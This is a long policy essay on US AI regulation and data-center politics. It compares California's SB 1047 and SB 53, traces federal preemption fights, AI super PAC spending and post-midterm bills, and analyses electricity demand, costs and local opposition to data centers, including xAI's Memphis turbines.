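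The AI Now Institute objects to politicians now describing regulation as a barrier to innovation and support for the industry as government's proper job. It points out that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but his company was fighting a safety bill fifteen months later. The institute also distrusts the government's testing, which was mostly voluntary and relied on companies for its standards. It complains that talk of extinction distracted lawmakers from harms AI already causes.

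Altman's reversal is good evidence that companies favor regulation more when it is a distant prospect. It does not show that any particular bill would have done more good than harm, because a company can oppose a bill out of self-interest and still be right about it. The remedy for testers who depend on industry is to hire better ones, which is consistent with the abundance movement's view of government.

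### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, is one of the country's most successful pro-housing legislators. His 2017 law, SB 35, required cities that had missed their housing targets to approve projects without a discretionary hearing if they met written standards. In February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, a bill on AI models larger than any then known to be on the market. It was mainly meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Wiener introduced a follow-up bill, SB 53, the next year.

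| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Before release | Test for critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model |
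| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeated violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 divided people who otherwise wanted to build more. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it, as did Y Combinator, the best-known investor in very young startups, and Dean Ball, who later spoke at the abundance conference. The AI Now Institute notes that eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the danger to California's "innovation economy". Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but said it was not certain. The AI Now Institute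 says the company had earlier opposed the bill, though in its July letter Anthropic had offered to support it if Wiener made changes, and he made many of them.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the final version the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to immense pressure. Newsom himself said that a law based on a model's size ignored how people would use the model, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection that the bill would miss some risks is quite different from Frazier's complaint about paralysis.

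The bill did not require anyone's permission to release a model, so it was less like a zoning board than its opponents suggested. But developers would have had to guess what a court would call an unreasonable risk, and a cautious company might have held back a useful model. SB 53 has no unreasonable-risk clause. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto, and eleven days later he signed Wiener's SB 79, which allows taller apartment buildings near train stations and major bus stops. SB 79 took vetoes away from local governments, and SB 53 gave AI companies duties without giving anyone a veto over their models. SB 53's weakness is that a company could publish a poor safety plan, follow it faithfully and comply with most of the law.

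Both bills also included CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, which is close to what Frazier wants for the whole country.

### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda" on July 5, 2024, during the fight over SB 1047. "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to giants like Google. They argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to startups, and promised to support politicians of either party who agreed with them. They objected to the government's treatment of cryptocurrency and AI, a proposed tax on gains from investments that owners have not yet sold, and regulators who stopped large companies from buying small ones. Later that month they endorsed Donald Trump.

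The agenda's general point about startups matches Frazier's, but it is a poor objection to SB 1047. Hardly any startup spends $100 million training one model, and a rule that applies only to the largest companies should normally help their smaller rivals. The firm's better argument was that the bill could hurt startups indirectly. Many startups build on models that larger companies such as Meta give away, and Meta might have stopped giving them away if it could be held responsible for what others did with them. That would have been a real loss, though nobody knows whether it would have happened.

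Frazier also disagrees with the agenda about acquisitions. He fears that compliance costs will push startups to sell to larger companies, while Andreessen and Horowitz complain that regulators prevent such sales, which are one of the main ways venture capitalists get paid. In November 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz issued a joint statement on AI policy with the leaders of Microsoft, asking governments to regulate misuse instead of the technology. This alliance with one of the world's largest companies makes it hard to treat their position as simply that of small companies against large ones.

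### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except general laws that treat AI like everything else and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. Leicht calls this design "empty" preemption in *Failing the Future*, an essay from spring 2026.

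Frazier called the broader debate the first high-stakes test of abundance in AI. Abundance advocates were on both sides. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had signed laws to allow more housing and, with misgivings, his state's AI law. He supported a pause on state AI rules, which Wiener opposed.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The vote was more lopsided than the actual opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

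Republicans kept trying to preempt state AI rules. In September, Cruz proposed a framework that would let companies apply for two-year waivers from some federal regulations and that also aimed to prevent "burdensome" state rules (Roll Call, 2025). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were promoting preemption again in November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill but failed.

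Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California as the state most affected, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016.

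In the order, Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, but told them not to override state laws on child safety or, except through general permitting reforms, on data center infrastructure. The administration was asking Congress to override state laws on how companies develop and use AI while keeping many of the local rules that can block construction.

States kept regulating AI. Within days, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest models, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. That similarity weakens the prediction that states would create fifty unrelated regimes, at least for the largest models. By June 2026, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

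### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Supporters of preemption also tried to change who sat in Congress. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

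Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of defeating a few critics so visibly that other politicians would keep quiet. Leicht, who is sympathetic to accelerationists, thought Bores was a poor target. Bores' proposals were moderate enough for many people in the industry to accept, and he used the attacks to raise money and become better known.

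According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, uses federal election records and puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman.

The network spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost. But Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will not be sending an opponent of regulation to Congress. No one can show that the money decided the race, since Lasher had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. A politician deciding whether to write an AI law could conclude from the race that doing so attracts powerful opponents, or that it attracts supporters with even more money.

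After the primary, the network became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

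### Preemption after the midterms

Some members of Congress started to offer federal AI rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on developing models but leave states free to regulate their use. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

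In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the preemption further. It would require safety plans and independent assessments from companies that spend heavily on AI research. The bill is much closer to Frazier's federal baseline than the moratorium was. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending there.

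Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, this gives them new power to block the administration as well as to legislate. From January, a bill that preempts state AI laws without setting federal rules will need Democratic votes, which it is unlikely to get, and strict federal rules will face a president who wants light regulation. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws will remain in place. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees divided government as an opening for modest legislation.

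The administration could still try to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and agencies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, says neither a president nor an agency can erase a state AI law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot do so alone, but an agency can sometimes override state law with a regulation. It can do this only if Congress has given it the authority, and Congress has passed no general AI law that does so.

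The table compares Andreessen's camp with the abundance advocates, who are divided on most of these questions.

| Issue | Andreessen Horowitz and its allies | Abundance advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Punish people who misuse AI, not those who develop models | **Divided.** Wiener's SB 1047 would have let the state sue developers over serious harm; the Abundance Institute prefers to rely on existing law |
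| Testing | No compulsory safety tests before release | **Divided.** Wiener sought yearly audits, which Frazier opposes; the Institute for Progress wants government to have its own expertise |
| Preemption | One national set of rules that overrides state laws | **Divided.** Frazier, Polis and the Abundance Institute favor limits on state laws; Wiener opposed the moratorium |
| Public investment | Mostly private investment, with some public data that startups can use | **Mostly agreed.** Wiener and Frazier both want public computing; libertarians are less keen |

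## Data centers and electricity as the test of building fast

Both camps want much more energy. Andreessen wants the world to eventually use at least a thousand times as much, and Klein and Thompson want enough clean power to replace coal and gas. AI companies made this goal more urgent because they wanted whole power plants' worth of electricity within a few years.

### How AI's power demand reached Washington

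In June 2024, the Institute for Progress began *Compute in America*, a series on the problem (Institute for Progress, 2024). In the last part, from early 2025, the institute warned that a single cluster of computers for training AI might soon need 5 gigawatts. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly needed about 0.03 gigawatts. The institute proposed "special compute zones", where government would help finance power plants and approve them quickly. In return, AI companies would protect their models from foreign spies. The institute wanted government to offer these benefits because a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't.

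Companies will pay a high price for power if they can have it soon, because idle chips are expensive. By the institute's figures, building a data center cost about $45,000 for each AI chip in it, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity cost about $560 a year per chip, 5% of that yearly cost. A chip that waits one month for power therefore wastes about $940, more than its electricity costs in a year.

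On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land that companies could lease for AI data centers. Lessees would have to pay all costs, including those of new power lines, and bring enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour. Companies usually promise only to buy as much clean power over a year as they use in total, which lets them run on gas at night. Lessees would also have to work with the government's AI Safety Institute to test their models for national security risks.

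The order sets ten lease terms and sixteen criteria for choosing among applicants, which cover matters such as wages, American-made chips and spare computing time for startups. Klein and Thompson's phrase "everything-bagel liberalism" fits much of this list, but it fits the terms on costs and clean power less well, because higher bills and dirtier air became two of the main complaints against data centers.

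A week later, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House, with President Trump beside them. They planned to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure within four years. OpenAI later put the plan's size at 10 gigawatts.

The Institute for Progress thought Biden's order did too little to speed up permits, required too little security and was wrong to rule out ordinary gas plants, which it expected to supply much of the power in the near term. Trump acted on the complaints about permits and gas. On July 23, 2025, he published his AI Action Plan and signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which revoked Biden's order. The new order mainly helps projects that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million. It lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power equipment for support, but not wind or solar. It sets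 no conditions on clean power, model security or testing, so companies get faster permits without having to provide the security the institute wanted in exchange.

The administration justified the plan partly by claiming that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China's grid grew (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The claim is wrong for electricity, because American generation has more than doubled since the early 1970s. But generation hardly grew between 2007 and 2021, so many utilities had little recent experience of expanding when AI companies began to need more power.

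### How much electricity is involved

A gigawatt is about what one large nuclear reactor produces, and a constant gigawatt adds up to 8.76 terawatt-hours over a year. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and it expects about 1,000 in 2030 under governments' stated policies.

*The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics* (Ford, 2026) describes protests against one of the largest proposals, Stratos, a 40,000-acre project in rural Utah that might use 9 gigawatts. That is twice the electricity the whole state uses now, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*.

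| Project or forecast | Constant load | Electricity per year | Compared with all data centers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt | 1 GW | 8.76 TWh | 1.8% |
| A 5-gigawatt training cluster | 5 GW | 44 TWh | 9% |
| Stratos | 9 GW | 79 TWh | 16% |
| Stargate's full plan | 10 GW | 88 TWh | 18% |
| The agency's projected rise, 2025 to 2030 | 59 GW | 515 TWh | 106% |

### What a large data center needs

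A developer first needs a large site near high-voltage lines and fiber-optic cable. The city or county decides whether zoning allows a data center there. Some places automatically allow data centers on industrial land, while others require a hearing where neighbors can object.

The developer then asks the local utility for a grid connection, and the utility studies whether its lines can carry the load. The Institute for Progress describes developers in Oregon who wanted to turn a closed tile factory into a data center. When they learned how extensive the utility's study would be, they decided to build their own power source.

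As demand grows, the region needs more power plants and transmission lines. The institute reports that a new line takes ten years on average, and that the country now builds about 500 miles a year, down from 4,000 in 2013. In *Compute in America*, a talk on the institute's proposals, Datta blames the risk of lawsuits for much of the delay, citing the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line between Iowa and Wisconsin, which took a decade to approve. Equipment is also a constraint, as GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold all it could make until after 2030.

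Companies that cannot wait for a grid connection put gas turbines on their own sites. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, so the operator normally needs an air permit.

| Step | Who mainly decides | What federal reform can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | City or county | Only projects on federal land |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator and state regulators | Rules for connecting to interstate transmission |
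| Power plants | State regulators, and federal ones for nuclear | Nuclear licenses, federal loans and plants on federal land |
| Transmission lines | Each state along the route | Reviews of lines that cross federal land |
| Air permits for on-site turbines | State or local agency, under federal rules | The rules, but not the local agency's work |

Trump's best-known permitting reform does little for most data centers. His plan calls for new exemptions from detailed review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the effects of their decisions. Most data centers are built on private land with private money, so they usually involve no major federal decision. The exemptions matter more for power lines across federal land. Changes to air and water rules could affect many more projects, and FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* describes these changes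 as chipping away at environmental protections.

### Who pays for the power

Supporters of rapid building argue that AI companies can finance a better grid for everyone. These companies have a lot of money and will sign long contracts for power that other buyers consider too expensive or risky. Microsoft, for example, agreed to buy the output of a Three Mile Island reactor so that its owner would restart it. Christian Britschgi argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that data centers' demand is also driving innovation in power generation. Heatmap describes a bill in Congress that would greatly expand the transmission grid and set rules to protect other customers from data centers' costs. Some environmental groups that oppose the bill as a whole support the part on transmission.

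Other customers gain if serving the data center costs less per unit of electricity than the existing average. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center with a constant load of about 230 megawatts then adds 2 terawatt-hours of sales a year, and everyone pays the same rate.

| Yearly cost of serving the data center | New rate per kilowatt-hour | Change for a home using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year |
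|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9.2 cents | Saves $83 |
| $200 million | 10 cents | None |
| $400 million | 11.7 cents | Pays $167 more |

The first row is likely where the grid has spare capacity, and the last row is likely where the utility has to build new plants and lines. The evidence is also mixed. A columnist in the Jewish World Review points out that electricity is cheaper, and its price is rising more slowly, in the states with the most data centers. This counts against the claim that data centers always raise prices, but it doesn't prove that they hold prices down, because companies look for states with cheap power.

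The best evidence on the other side comes from PJM, a grid operator that serves all or part of 13 states. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. These payments rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $14.7 billion for 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later figure to data centers, including some not yet built.

The AI Now Institute objects that the public pays for AI infrastructure through taxes as well as electricity bills. The institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* reports that states give up almost $2 million in tax breaks for each job, and cites a utility's finding that data centers create a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries. The jobs comparison would make any industry that runs mostly on electricity look bad, and it leaves out the taxes data centers pay. The objection to tax breaks is stronger. A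 company that loses more from a month's delay than it spends on a year's electricity will choose a site mainly for how soon it can get power, so many of the tax breaks probably gain states very little.

The New Republic adds that data centers now outbid home builders for land. This can happen near existing clusters, but data centers take up little land overall. Reason reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, has about 200 data centers totaling 47 million square feet, or 1.7 square miles in a county of about 520. Even if the sites cover several times as much land as the buildings, zoning that forbids apartments on most other land limits housing far more.

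Another risk is that the forecasts are wrong. In 1999 two writers in *Forbes* predicted that computers and the internet would use half of America's electricity within a decade, which was many times too high. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in the world's data centers grew more than sixfold while their electricity use rose only about 6%, because the equipment became much more efficient. Current forecasts also differ. The Institute for Progress thought AI data centers could add more than 130 gigawatts of capacity worldwide in five years. Even if they used only two-thirds of that capacity on average, they would draw 87 gigawatts, well above the 59 gigawatts that the International Energy Agency projects for all data centers.

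Developers also inflate the forecasts by requesting power for the same project from several utilities. In 2025 Ohio regulators made new data centers in one utility's territory pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved, even if they used less. Requests there fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Such a rule filters out speculative projects and protects other customers from paying for power lines built for data centers that never open.

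### Whether the boom refutes the abundance argument

In The New Republic, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis uses data centers to challenge the abundance movement's central claim that America has trouble building because too many people can block projects. Gyauch-Lewis argues that companies are nonetheless building data centers very quickly. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, supports the point about speed, reporting that projects move faster in the United States than in most other countries and that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025.

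The data center boom refutes the broad claim that America can no longer build, but in one respect it supports Klein and Thompson's narrower claim about housing, clean energy and public works. A company can put a data center on one private site in whichever county welcomes it, but a transmission line has to cross many counties, any of which may object. The data center therefore takes a year or two to build, while the line takes ten. The New Republic reports that gas supplies more than three-quarters of the on-site power that data centers are now adding. Much of that gas power is being added because the grid is slow to expand.

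Gyauch-Lewis also argues that residents are using tools the movement wants to weaken, including public hearings, air quality rules and lawsuits. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the pro-abundance magazine *The Argument*, replied that developers have little trouble building data centers and don't need a movement to help them, and that the core abundance groups are working on laws unrelated to data centers. In *An Argument with The Argument*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) answers that opponents have blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars.

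Both can be right about the obstacles. If the total were $60 billion, it would be about 9% of the $670 billion that Carnegie says the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. That would be a serious loss for particular developers but a small one for the industry. Demsas is less convincing about the movement, because Inclusive Abundance chose AI as a core policy area.

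### xAI in Memphis

The New Republic's main example is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024. xAI says it had the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days. The grid could not supply enough power that quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines, as many as 35 by the spring of 2025. It ran them without air permits, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment that critics said did not apply. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some members of the city council knew nothing about the operation. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

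Leaving 100,000 chips idle would waste about $94 million a month, based on the Institute for Progress's cost figures. At that rate, waiting six months for a permit would have cost xAI more than $560 million, which helps explain why it didn't wait.

People living nearby already had badly polluted air, but it is less certain how much worse the turbines made it. City tests in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but did not measure ozone, which turbine emissions help form.

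Gyauch-Lewis presents Memphis as an example of building without the bottlenecks that Klein and Thompson criticize. The case is a good argument against weakening air rules, as Trump's plan proposes, and against secret deals with local officials, but a weaker argument for giving neighbors a veto. An air permit limits a measurable harm, and an operator that meets the limit can usually go ahead even if neighbors object. Klein and Thompson accept that the environmental laws of the 1970s worked. A health department with enough staff to decide on permits within weeks, and the will to stop turbines that had none, could have protected residents without delaying the project for long, though this would take more state capacity.

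### Citizens' voice and the vote

Klein has admitted that this part of his program is unfinished. When Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler which objection troubled him most, he said that abundance "does not know what to do about the question of voice". He wants people to be able to say that a project will harm them. But like Frazier, he complains that hearings on an apartment building leave out its future residents, and he adds that the people who understand federal comment periods are mostly lobbyists. He compared California, which failed to build 500 miles of high-speed rail, with China, which built 23,000 miles in the same period under a government that can override individual rights. He wanted a balance between the two but said it was hard to know where to set it.

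Klein also pointed out that nobody asked for some procedures. San Francisco planned to spend $1.7 million on a public toilet because agencies had added steps for years and no one had the power to refuse them. Reformers can remove such steps without silencing anyone. Data centers are a harder case because many residents don't want them built.

Residents also differ in how well they can object. On the Niskanen Center podcast *Data center expansion and the AI backlash* (Grossmann, 2026), Vasundhara Kaul of Purdue University reports that counties with larger nonwhite populations have more data centers, even after accounting for population, available land and state tax policy. The pattern has large exceptions, such as Loudoun, one of the richest counties in the country. Kaul and her co-author Daniel Schiff think better regulation is possible but warn that powerful communities tend to push harms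 onto weaker ones. If they are right, stronger local vetoes would protect the places that organize best and send more projects to places like southwest Memphis. Pollution limits that apply everywhere would protect both kinds of places.

Public opinion turned against data centers quickly. *The New Republic* cites a *Politico* poll in which 37% of Americans supported data centers and 28% opposed them. It also cites Morning Consult polling in which support for a ban on building them went from 2 points below opposition in October 2025 to 5 points above it in November. That November, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission after campaigning on power bills, and a Democrat who ran against data centers unseated a Republican legislator in Loudoun County. Prince George's County in Maryland, St. Charles in Missouri and several counties in Georgia and Indiana paused new construction.

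In 2026 Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed new AI data centers in their area (cited in Wachtel, *The Data-Center Panic Is Overblown*). This figure is not directly comparable with the *Politico* result, because people often accept something in general but oppose it nearby. *Occupy Springfield* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the 71% included a majority of Republicans, and that Republicans in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas were breaking with Trump over the issue.

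Some local officials have lost their seats for approving data centers, according to Wachtel. Klein's complaint that hearings attract an unrepresentative few applies much less to elections, because far more people vote than attend hearings.

His other complaint, that the people who would benefit live elsewhere, does apply, though less strongly than it does to housing. A family that cannot find a home near work loses a great deal. AI users hardly notice when one county refuses a data center, as long as the company can build in enough other places. A statewide moratorium, which New York lawmakers proposed in 2026, would rule out many of those places at once.

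Companies can still try to change voters' minds by paying for their own grid upgrades and cleaner power, as Biden's order would have required on federal land. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, paying double for electricity would raise a data center's yearly cost by less than 5%.
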